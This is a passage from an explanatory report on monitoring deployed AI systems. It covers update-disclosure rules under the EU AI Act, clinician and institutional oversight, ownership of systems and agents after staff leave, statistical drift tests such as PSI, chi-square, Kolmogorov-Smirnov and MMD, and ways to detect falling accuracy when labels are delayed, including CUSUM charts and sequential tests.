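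The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after some large or unplanned changes, but many smaller ones don't trigger it. Engineers track the smaller changes, usually in records written for other engineers. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for this gap. Let m(t) be a list of measurements of the system at time t, such as its accuracy and its robustness. Cut-off points sort these measurements into levels. In their simplest illustration, which uses accuracy alone, the cut-offs are 0.68 and 0.9, and crossing one calls for action. Within a level, the provider discloses the update made at time t if

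Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε,

where t₀ is the date of deployment, Δ measures the difference between the two lists, and ε is a threshold chosen for that use. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

In their stroke example, new firmware on the hospital network's scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the program now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients. To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose overall performance rises from 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, the share of patients over 75 with a transfer recommendation rises from 0.30 to 0.42, and ε is 0.05.

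- If the list contains only overall performance, Δ = 0.01 and the doctors hear nothing.
- If it also contains the transfer rate for patients over 75, Δ = 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13 and the provider must disclose the update.

The rule therefore works only if someone decided in advance to measure what changed. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right measurements or thresholds. The provider may also prefer a high ε, since it would face awkward questions after every notice. Under their scheme, however, it would have to document its decision not to disclose.

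Another problem with comparing each update only with the version first deployed is that the rule can miss a rollback. Suppose the doctors learn of the higher transfer rate and get used to it, and the provider then rolls the update back. The measurements return to their original values, so Δ falls to zero and the rule requires no notice, even though the doctors face another abrupt change. Also comparing each update with the last version users knew about would fix this, while the comparison with the original would still catch small updates that add up to a large change.

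Ferrario and Hatherley's example ends four days after the update, when a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) follows the program's advice to monitor a patient who needed a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Neither can show that the registrar knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a short banner in the program with a summary one click away, a fuller log for auditors, and a record that the hospital received and acknowledged the notice.

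Ferrario and Hatherley hold that decisions made after an acknowledged disclosure rest on appropriate reliance. That seems too optimistic. A tired registrar can dismiss a banner without changing how they read the next recommendation, and the record might then mainly shift blame onto them. The case is imaginary, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing how different notices affect what people do to future work.

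Interviews provide some support for writing different notices for different readers. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews held in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a system's output, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The sample is small, but update notices written by AI experts may be of little use to clinicians. The clinicians also reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors.

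### Do clinicians keep watch after launch?

Many hospitals rely on doctors to catch mistakes in the AI recommendations they receive. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The paper calls the assumption behind this advice fragile because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention.

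Checking individual outputs is also a poor way to detect a trend. Suppose a doctor sees three patients a week who are over 75 and have suspected strokes. At the invented transfer rates above, the doctor would see about 0.9 transfer recommendations a week before the update and 1.3 after it, a difference far too small to notice. To detect the change, somebody has to add up the cases from the whole hospital.

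*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and initial testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch.

That finding doesn't fully support the headline. Yesil does not name the review's authors or title, or explain how they chose the 12 studies, so a reader can't tell whether these projects were typical or how long each study followed its system after launch. A paper about a model's accuracy might also leave out a committee of doctors that meets monthly to discuss it. Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and every paper reported fully, a sample of 12 would contain no such mechanism about one time in twenty if 22% of all projects had one.

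Other evidence suggests that some monitoring happens, but unevenly. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after implementation in 2024, though most of those lacked continuous drift detection. That figure doesn't contradict the review, because analysts can monitor a system without involving any doctors. But *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working agent, built into electronic health records, whose monitoring combines live feedback from clinicians with technical checks and cost tracking. It also reports that such examples are rare. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, is probably a better guide than the count of zero. It concludes that governance after deployment exists but is "incompletely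 specified" and "unevenly operationalised".

### What vendors and hospitals ask of each other

Vendors and hospitals tend to emphasise each other's duties. Balci writes in *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, published by the radiology AI company deepc, that accountability "always rests with the institution". In Dyrda's *'AI is a living organism'* (2026), the chief medical information officers of two US health organisations discuss what vendors owe health systems once a product is in use.

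A brief from the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties and holds each accountable for its own part, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The association has an interest in not leaving doctors with all the liability, but the division is sensible. Balci has a point, because the hospital is the party that can stop using a program immediately, but it can hardly answer for the effects of an update that nobody told it about.

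A contract can settle much of this. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends using procurement and governance to divide monitoring duties explicitly between provider and deployer. Its list of things to monitor includes input drift and software updates, which a provider is often well placed to track. It also includes late diagnoses, doctors' decisions to override the system, and use outside the approved purpose, which mostly become apparent in the hospital. For the stroke program, the company might promise to notify the hospital of each update and include results by age group, and the hospital might send back monthly counts of confirmed strokes. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) urges organisations that use AI in clinical trials to demand validation documents, continued monitoring and a contractual right to audit, and a hospital could ask for the same.

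The best time to ask a vendor about access for monitoring is before signing the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a pre-contract checklist from an NHS trust, one of the bodies that run public hospitals in England. Staff based the checklist on gaps in procurement, governance and monitoring that they found while deploying AI, mainly a fracture-detection system. The trust has tried it on later projects of its own but does not count that as independent validation.

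### When the owner leaves

All these arrangements depend on someone at the hospital reading the notices. At some US academic medical centres, one person decides which models to use, without consistent requirements for evaluating them, according to a study described in *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* (Becker's Hospital Review). This can work well while that person is in the job, but may stop working when they leave.

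When a system's owner leaves, the system usually keeps running. The provider's warning that it will retire a pinned version goes to a closed mailbox, and alerts collect on a dashboard that nobody opens. The next owner may find an alert threshold of 30% with no explanation for the choice. At the IRS, sudden departures left the remaining staff unsure which projects were still active.

Naming a deputy helps if one person resigns, but not if the organisation dissolves the whole team. It is safer to assign ownership to a post, with the next manager up inheriting the system by default, and to require people to hand over their systems when they leave the job. The organisation can also ask every owner to confirm twice a year that they are still responsible for the system.

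If nobody confirms that they own a system, the right response depends on what the system does. A program that drafts newsletters can be switched off. Switching off the stroke program without warning might be more dangerous than leaving it without an owner for a few days, so a senior manager should receive an urgent request to appoint one.

### AI agents that outlast their creators

Agents make ownership harder to establish because an employee can set one up in minutes and it can act without anyone present. Suppose an analyst at the bank creates an agent that checks suppliers' invoices every night and pays the small ones. If it uses the analyst's own login, the bank's records attribute its payments to the analyst. When the analyst leaves, the IT department closes the login, the agent stops, and suppliers start to complain. If the agent has its own API key, it may keep paying invoices for months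 after the analyst leaves, with nobody checking them.

An identifier is a label that shows which agent took an action. A credential, such as a digital token, lets the agent into a system and limits what it can do there. The bank could tie both to a named employee, so that its records showed agent 17 paying an invoice on that employee's behalf. A monitoring team could then give the agent its own baseline and would know whom to ask when its behaviour changed.

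An expiry date on an agent's access token adds protection when everybody has forgotten the agent. If the token lasts 90 days and only the responsible employee can renew it, the agent loses access within 90 days of that person's departure. This fails if a script renews the token. When one agent starts another, the new agent's token needs to name the same employee and expire no later than the original token.

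Standards for this were immature when NIST gathered its evidence in 2025. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth 2.0 with credentials specifically for agents. OAuth 2.0 is the standard protocol for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Extending it makes sense because many online services already use it. But one workshop participant complained that the web had no standard way even to find out which sites use AI or which models they run.

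Labelling what an agent writes is less dependable than controlling its access. Rao and colleagues cite a finding by Chan and colleagues that hostile users can easily remove watermarks, hidden signals that mark a text as AI-generated. An agent can't as easily drop a credential it needs to get into a payment system.

Chan and colleagues also raise a privacy objection. An identifier may reveal nothing about an agent's user by itself, but an outsider could be helped to work out who the user is by the times and details of the agent's activities, which might appear in an incident report. For example, a personal agent might book a clinic appointment, a train ticket and a hotel room under the same identifier. Anyone who obtained all three records could link them and learn from the name on the hotel booking who was going to the clinic.

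Giving the agent a different identifier for each service would make such links harder to draw, if only the issuer could connect the identifiers. It would also make it harder to notice one agent misbehaving on several services. The objection matters less for the bank's invoice agent, because that agent handles the bank's own business and the bank needs to be able to reach the employee responsible for it. The bank could still restrict who sees the full record, since a log of everything an agent does for an employee is also partly a log of that employee's work.

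## How can a monitor tell that inputs or operating conditions have changed?

A team that can read a system's inputs and logs can detect many changes by tracking simple statistics. For example, suppose the median yearly income among a day's applicants is normally between $35,000 and $45,000. If another department sends monthly figures instead of yearly ones, the median will drop to about $3,000, and a program that checks it every day will raise an alert.

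### Checks that need no statistics

Naveed and colleagues list several properties that teams monitor in prepared data, including its schema (whether each field exists and has the right type), completeness and freshness. Tools such as TensorFlow Data Validation can infer the expected schema from past data and flag departures from it. These checks require few resources and catch ordinary faults, such as a renamed field that arrives empty or a nightly file that is three days old.

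A schema doesn't define what a number means, however. Alenezi describes data contracts, which are agreements between data producers and users that cover meaning and quality as well as format. Defining income in a contract as "yearly, before tax, in dollars" rather than "a positive number" rules out monthly figures, but someone still has to write a check for each clause.

Changes in operating conditions often leave simple records. A program can compare the current versions of the model, code and settings with an approved list, count hourly requests, and list the accounts that send them. If traffic doubles, a new group may have started using the system, or a faulty program may be submitting every application twice. A previously unseen branch code or language is worth checking even if it appears only once.

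To decide which changes matter, the team needs a written statement of the conditions for which it validated the system. The bank's statement might look like this.

| Condition at approval | Check | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants aged 18 to 75, loans up to $20,000 | Flag any value outside the range | A campaign attracts requests for $40,000 |
| Yearly income before tax | Compare each day's median with its usual range | A department sends monthly incomes |
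| Applications from the website and branches | List the accounts that send requests | A car dealer's program starts sending applications |
| Named versions of the model, code and threshold | Compare with the approved list every day | An update changes how the code rounds ages |
| 300 to 600 applications a day | Count requests | A branch's connection fails and its applications stop |
| Score helps staff decide on new loans | Ask the owner | Staff use it to choose whom to phone about late payments |

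The model may be right about a case outside the range, but the bank has no test results for such cases, so sending them to a loan officer would be sensible. Checking each field separately misses impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of credit history, because the age and the length of history would each pass.

A change of purpose, the last row of the table, is the hardest to detect automatically because it may leave the inputs unchanged. The most practical method is to ask the owner at regular intervals, perhaps when they confirm that they are still responsible for the system. An owner can tick a box marked "purpose unchanged" without thinking, so it would be better to ask which decisions the score influenced last month and who made them, and then compare the answer with the approved purpose.

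Owners don't always know how a model's output is used. Alenezi's list of common maintenance problems includes "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs it. A new account in the access log is therefore a good reason to ask the owner again before the next scheduled date. No log will show a colleague copying scores from a spreadsheet, so it also helps to ask a few of the people who receive the scores. For a high-risk system, a wrong answer can also have legal consequences. Ferrario and Hatherley include an unforeseen change of purpose among the changes that can trigger a new assessment under the EU AI Act.

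### The population stability index

When all of these checks pass, the mix of cases may still have changed. Banks commonly measure this with the population stability index. An analyst divides a variable into bins, finds the share of cases in each bin at the baseline (e, for expected) and now (a, for actual), and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e),

where Σ means adding up over the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. If a bin grows, both factors are positive, and if it shrinks, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. Suppose the bank groups applicants by the length of their credit record.

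| Credit record | Baseline share (e) | Current share (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over ten years | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Three to ten years | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under three years | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.063 |

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading: below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. At 0.063, the bank's applicants count as stable. But if those with under three years of credit history are the hard cases from the first section, on which the model is 70% accurate instead of 95%, this "stable" shift lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 87.5%.

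Other measures lead to a different conclusion about the same figures. du Pisanie and colleagues propose a weighted average of effect sizes, in which each bin's change is divided by a measure of its normal spread, and they suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. The bank's shift comes to 0.15. They also suggest measuring the overlap between the two distributions by adding up the smaller share in each bin. Here the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 90%. A manager can understand "90% of the mix is the same" without training, but the figure doesn't show whether the other 10% matters.

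The limits for the index are conventions, and they vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls any value above 0.2 significant. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) simulates a language model that sorts customers' messages to a bank into five categories. Balance enquiries rise from 25% of messages to 40%, and the shares of the other categories also change. The index is about 0.201, which is significant by *Metric Hub*'s limit but small by the other convention.

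Rare bins also cause problems. If a bin is empty in one of the two periods, the index becomes infinite. Analysts avoid this by merging bins or dropping the term, but either choice changes the result. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single rare bin can dominate the total and cause false alarms. For example, a bin that grows from 0.1% of cases to 3% contributes about 0.1, while one that grows by the same amount from 40% contributes only 0.002. This sensitivity is sometimes useful, because the bank has hardly tested its model on a group that was almost absent from the baseline.

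### Significance and size

A chi-square test addresses a different question, namely how surprising the current shares would be if the underlying mix had stayed the same. With a fixed baseline and m current cases, the statistic is

χ² = m Σ (a − e)² / e.

For the bank's shift, the sum is 0.01/0.5 + 0 + 0.01/0.2 = 0.07. Multiplying this by the number of applicants gives a statistic of 7 for 100 applicants and 700 for 10,000. With three bins, chance alone produces a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so both results are statistically significant by the usual standard.

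The mix has changed by the same amount in both cases, and the index is 0.063 in both. The larger sample gives much stronger evidence that the change is real, but it doesn't make the change any bigger or more harmful. With enough data, even a trivial shift is statistically significant. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a sample of 100,000 customers in which the share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%, a change few bankers would rebuild a model over. A standard test still rejects stability, with a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once or twice in a thousand tries.

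Fixed limits on the index have the opposite weakness because they ignore sample size. Ba, building on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, explains that if nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the sample size roughly follows a chi-square distribution. A small branch with 100 applicants and ten bins would therefore exceed 0.1 about 35% of the time by chance alone, while a head office with 10,000 applicants would almost never do so. At the head office, a real shift could be much larger than chance variation and still stay under the limit.

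The size of the baseline sample matters too. If the bank's baseline also came from only 100 applicants, the multiplier m becomes nm/(n + m), where n is the baseline sample size. The multiplier is then 50, and 50 × 0.063 is about 3.1, so the shift is no longer significant. Ba calculates that with five categories and two samples of equal size, using the fixed-baseline formula raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31.5%.

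A result that isn't significant may only mean that the sample was too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bank's shift with the chi-square test, an analyst needs roughly 140 applicants. A shift a tenth as large, from 50/30/20 to 49/30/21, needs about 14,000, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the shift. Ba therefore advises calculating the chance of detection before drawing conclusions from a monitor that has raised no alarm, and reporting a shift's size and the categories responsible alongside any p-value. A team could start by deciding the smallest shift it would act on.

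### Tests that compare two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the values of a variable, such as income, in an old and a new sample without grouping them into bins. For each value, it finds the share of cases at or below that value in each sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30% of earlier applicants earned $30,000 or less and 42% of current ones do, the gap at that point is 12 percentage points.

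The test works for incomes and model scores but not for categories with no natural order, such as whether someone applied online, by phone or in a branch. It also examines only one variable at a time. Suppose half of last year's applicants had high incomes and wanted large loans, while the other half had low incomes and wanted small ones. This year, high earners want small loans and low earners want large ones. Half the incomes are still high and half the loans are still large, so separate tests on income and loan size find no change, even though the bank's risk is now very different.

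Testing more columns separately raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated columns and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, that chance is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of columns, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm down but makes small shifts harder to detect.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the columns together. A function called a kernel gives each pair of cases a similarity, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The squared discrepancy is then

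average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If both samples come from the same distribution, old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is near zero. A program estimates how large a value chance could produce by mixing the two samples, splitting them at random and recalculating, often hundreds of times. This method can detect the swap between incomes and loans because the new pairs of values lie far from the old ones. But it does not directly show which column changed, its results depend on the choice of kernel, and it becomes less sensitive when there are very many columns. It is also slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, and 100,000 cases make about five billion pairs.

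Analysts can apply these tests to a model's outputs or internal workings as well as its raw inputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a classifier's scores on recent cases and MMD to its embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent each input. The MMD test can detect a change in the kind of input even when the distribution of scores stays the same.

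Another approach is to train a separate classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of the data, with equal numbers of old and new cases, and tests it on the other half. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference. If it does much better, looking at the cases it most confidently labelled as new is often the quickest way to understand what has changed. The classifier may miss shifts in small samples because it has too little data to learn from. It can also rely on irrelevant differences. If the data included application numbers that rise over time, for example, it would separate old from new cases perfectly even if the applicants had not changed.

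### How well the tests work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published the best-known comparison of detection methods, *Failing Loudly*. They altered two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They added noise, rotated or enlarged images, removed examples of one class, and made small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected, then gave each method between 10 and 10,000 images and repeated the tests on five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

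| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on an image classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best-performing method tests a classifier's output probabilities, which an organisation that already runs a classifier can do with little extra work. Testing each output separately worked about as well as testing them jointly, which surprised the researchers. These results are averages, and detection rates varied widely between shifts. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected light noise only 10% of the time, but it caught the strongest rotations and enlargements every time. The percentages would change with a different selection of shifts, so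 they are a poor guide to how often a monitor would succeed at a bank or hospital.

A recent comparison on business data was less encouraging. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) first reproduced some results from *Failing Loudly*, with average errors of three to five percentage points. They then tried five tests on about 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer where most of them work. The data had no real outcomes, so they created an artificial label and changed the rule that produced it, abruptly in some trials and gradually in others. They divided the data into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed baseline.

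Three of the five tests raised an alarm on almost every block, whether or not anything had changed. Two columns of identification numbers caused this in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Pullu and colleagues had sampled the first rows of the baseline and of each block, and the identifiers differed systematically between the two samples. The gap in these columns was about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 for the change they were looking for. Removing the identifiers or sampling both periods in the same way would probably avoid the problem, though they have not yet tested either remedy.

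A faster, approximate version of MMD did best. When the new rule altered between 5% and 10% of all labels, it flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When the rule altered fewer than 0.6% of labels, it flagged none of the affected blocks. The researchers set its threshold partly on the same unaffected blocks they used to measure false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate may be slightly higher than 3.2%. The test data also included the artificial label, so these results don't show how well the method works on inputs alone.

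In both comparisons, researchers introduced the changes themselves, as is typical of the field. Naveed and colleagues found that only nine of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. The comparisons are more useful for learning how a method can fail than for predicting its success rate on a new system.

### Choosing a baseline and a window

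Every method above depends on which datasets the team compares. The natural baseline is the data the team used to validate the system, because the test results apply to that data. If the provider won't share it, the deployer can use data from an early period of operation, provided it has checked that the system worked well then.

Some teams instead compare each month with the one before. This moving baseline is good for finding sudden breaks but can miss slow change. Suppose the bank's share of hard cases rises by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 35% over 15 months. The index is about 0.0006 between the first two months and stays tiny for each later month-to-month comparison. Between the original baseline and the final month, it is 0.115. Running both comparisons takes little work and covers both sudden and slow change.

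The window is the stretch of recent data used in each comparison. A short window can reveal a change quickly, but it contains few cases, so only large shifts stand out. Lengthening it adds cases but can mix those from before and after a change. A branch that receives 140 applications a month could probably detect the shift from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 after a month. It would need about eight years to detect the shift to 49/30/21, so it can't realistically promise to catch a change that small.

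Many inputs also vary with the time of day and the time of year. In the Trendyol data, all five tests flagged one block in which the researchers had changed nothing. They attribute this to the block's boundary cutting across daytime traffic. A bank that lends to students every September would see something similar. Comparing this September with last September removes the seasonal pattern, but it also hides any fault that was already there last year. It is safer to build the baseline from several ordinary periods and record how much they differ.

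A large change in a small group can be hard to detect in the combined data. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best method, given 100 images, detected 64% of shifts when every image was affected but only 25% when one in ten was. If one of a hospital's ten scanners gets new software, checking each scanner separately will find the change sooner, provided that each one produces enough images. Changes can also cancel out. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, one shift may raise predicted defaults while another lowers them, leaving the average prediction the same even though the applicants are quite different. Checking every possible subgroup would produce too many false alarms, so it makes sense to choose groups in advance by site, equipment, type of user or known weakness of the model.

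Even a well-chosen comparison won't show why the numbers changed. For example, du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender looks up everybody's record for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to every file. Applicants are no riskier than before, but the index rises just as it would if they were. The researchers exclude this case as unstable measurement because they are interested in changes to the population, but it still matters to the bank, whose model may now refuse people who would have repaid.

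### Why input shift is a poor guide to accuracy

Some large shifts do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues tested an object-recognition model on photographs taken from angles absent from its training data. Their methods detected the shift easily, but the model's accuracy held up.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that looks for tumours in images of tissue. They compared baseline images from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner with images from two other hospitals that each used a different type. To give the difference scores a scale, they divided them by how much random batches from the baseline differed from the whole baseline.

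Images from both new hospitals differed from the baseline by about 25 times the usual variation on two measures, one of them MMD. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen tumour image higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On a third measure, the shift was about twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose as at the one where it fell.

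Two hospitals are too few to say how often this happens. The factor of 25 is also less alarming than it sounds, because the batches came from the baseline itself and differed from it only through random sampling. Comparing months or similar hospitals would have given a larger "usual" variation and a smaller factor. But the direction of the results is enough to show that a hospital can't judge the damage from the size of the shift.

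A model's performance can also fall without input monitors reliably detecting a change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a 22-input classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three most influential inputs found no significant change, and a check on combinations of inputs never raised an alert.

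Tests that use only the inputs cannot detect a change that affects only the correct answers. Pullu and colleagues also used artificial data streams in which the inputs keep the same distribution while the rule linking them to the answer changes. In four of the five families of streams, the population stability index, the chi-square test and two similar measures, applied to each input separately, detected nothing. In the fifth, they detected a flaw in how the data was generated rather than the changed rule. Several tests that also had access to the answers, which for the bank would be records of who repaid, detected the change in every family.

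## How is falling accuracy detected when correct answers come late or never?

To detect a fall in accuracy that input monitors miss, the bank needs records of who repaid. Engineers call such recorded answers labels. If every label were prompt and correct, the bank could simply count the model's errors. But labels often arrive late or cost a lot to collect, and people's responses to a model's predictions can change the labels.

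### Late, missing and disputed answers

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether borrowers will default within two years. If the model gets worse this January, the bank won't have full results for January's loans until two years later. It can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest the same approach for hospitals. For example, staff could check a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days. An early sign can mislead if its link with the final outcome changes. If the bank starts to offer payment holidays, fewer borrowers will miss early payments, but just as many may default later.

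The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the model starts to refuse good borrowers, the records of accepted loans may look no worse than before. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the losses.

In a hospital, the correct answer can be a matter of judgement. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is hard to recognise while it is developing. Doctors normally label cases by reviewing patients' notes, but this takes too long for thousands of patients, so researchers usually apply a rule to the electronic records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which count patients as having sepsis if their organs are failing around the time of a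 suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore doesn't count as a case, and if the model misses it too, the miss isn't counted as an error.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

Suppose a hospital program raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. The records then show that only ten of the 100 patients deteriorated, so the program's precision appears to be 10%, when it would have been measured as 40% if the doctors had ignored the alerts.

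Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They relabelled some untreated patients with alerts as treated, and changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions did not change. Guessing would score 0.5, so at 0.24 the model appears to rank patients backwards. A manager who trusted that figure might switch off a program that was saving lives.

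Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If a sepsis alert prompts staff to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. Wong, Currey and colleagues say this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates stayed close to past levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from an older model.

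Feng and colleagues say the best approach statistically is to withhold predictions for a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on that group. This raises an ethical problem, because once staff rely on the warnings, patients without them may get worse care.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the program. For precision, their formula is

corrected precision = observed precision − CE / share of patients with alerts,

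where CE is the change that the program causes in the overall rate of bad outcomes. In the example, it prevents 30 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.03. Alerts go to a tenth of patients, and the corrected precision is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40, which is the right answer.

This worked well in simulations of a million patients, but a real hospital doesn't know CE and has to estimate how much the treatment helps. The estimate must account for everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no test can confirm that it does. The method also assumes that the program influences doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. But many hospital models, including the sepsis model in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, recalculate their scores every few minutes.

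Under these assumptions, the problem doesn't affect one figure, the share of patients without an alert who stay well. The program doesn't change how doctors treat those patients, so a hospital can track this share directly. If the share falls, the model may be missing more cases, or the hospital's patients may be sicker.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a different kind of model, which predicts a patient's outcome under a specific treatment. A hospital using such a model could compare each prediction with the results of patients who received that treatment, though it would still have to adjust for the reasons doctors chose it.

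### Cumulative sum charts

When labels are reliable, the remaining problem is telling a real decline from ordinary variation. A model with a 5% error rate will make more errors in some weeks than in others. If the bank sets an alarm at 10%, it will miss a lasting rise to 8%, but an alarm set at 6% will often go off when nothing has changed.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become convincing. Each week, the team calculates

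S = max(0, previous S + error − expected error − allowance).

The allowance is a margin for unimportant variation. An alarm goes off when S passes a fixed limit. Suppose the expected error is 5%, the allowance is one percentage point and the limit is 4.

| Week | Error rate | Error − expected error − allowance | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8% | 2 | 5 |

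In the first week the sum would be −1, so the formula resets it to zero. Without the reset, a long run of good weeks would push the sum far below zero, which could hide a later decline. The alarm goes off in week four, although no single week showed a large change.

The right limit depends on how many labels arrive each week. If the true error rate stays at 5% and the team receives 50 labels a week, these settings produce a false alarm about every 15 weeks on average. With 200 labels a week, the average time between false alarms is about two and a half years, because the measured weekly error rate varies less. A team with few labels can raise the limit, but it will then detect real declines later.

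The chart also doesn't shorten the wait for labels. If the bank waits two years for each outcome, the alarm in week four concerns loans it made two years earlier.

Feng and colleagues point out that control charts like this one come from manufacturing, where data are much more uniform than in hospitals. Seasonal illness can push up the error rate every winter, so they suggest modelling known patterns first and charting what remains. An alarm also doesn't show whether the model now receives harder cases or the right answers have changed. To distinguish the two, Feng and colleagues suggest testing whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In their simulation of a program that forecasts low blood pressure, both the average input and this relation changed at the 30th patient, and the charts raised an alarm at the 35th.

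### Tests that allow continual checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst decides in advance when to look at the data. If a team runs a new test every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting all the accumulated data each week raises the chance more slowly, but still to well above 5%.

A sequential test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm under control however often the team looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 5% to 10%. After each error, the gambler's money doubles, because an error is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%. After each correct prediction, it is multiplied by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

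0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1,

so the gambler can expect no profit. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can check after every case and raise an alarm at $20, and its total risk of a false alarm will never exceed 5%. This holds as long as the chance of an error on each new case is no more than 5%, whatever happened before.

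If the error rate doubles to 10%, the money typically reaches $20 after about 145 labelled cases. At 8%, it takes roughly 525 cases. A rise to only 7% might never trigger the alarm, because the gambler is betting on a larger change and slowly loses money. Spreading the stake over several possible error rates fixes this but delays detection somewhat.

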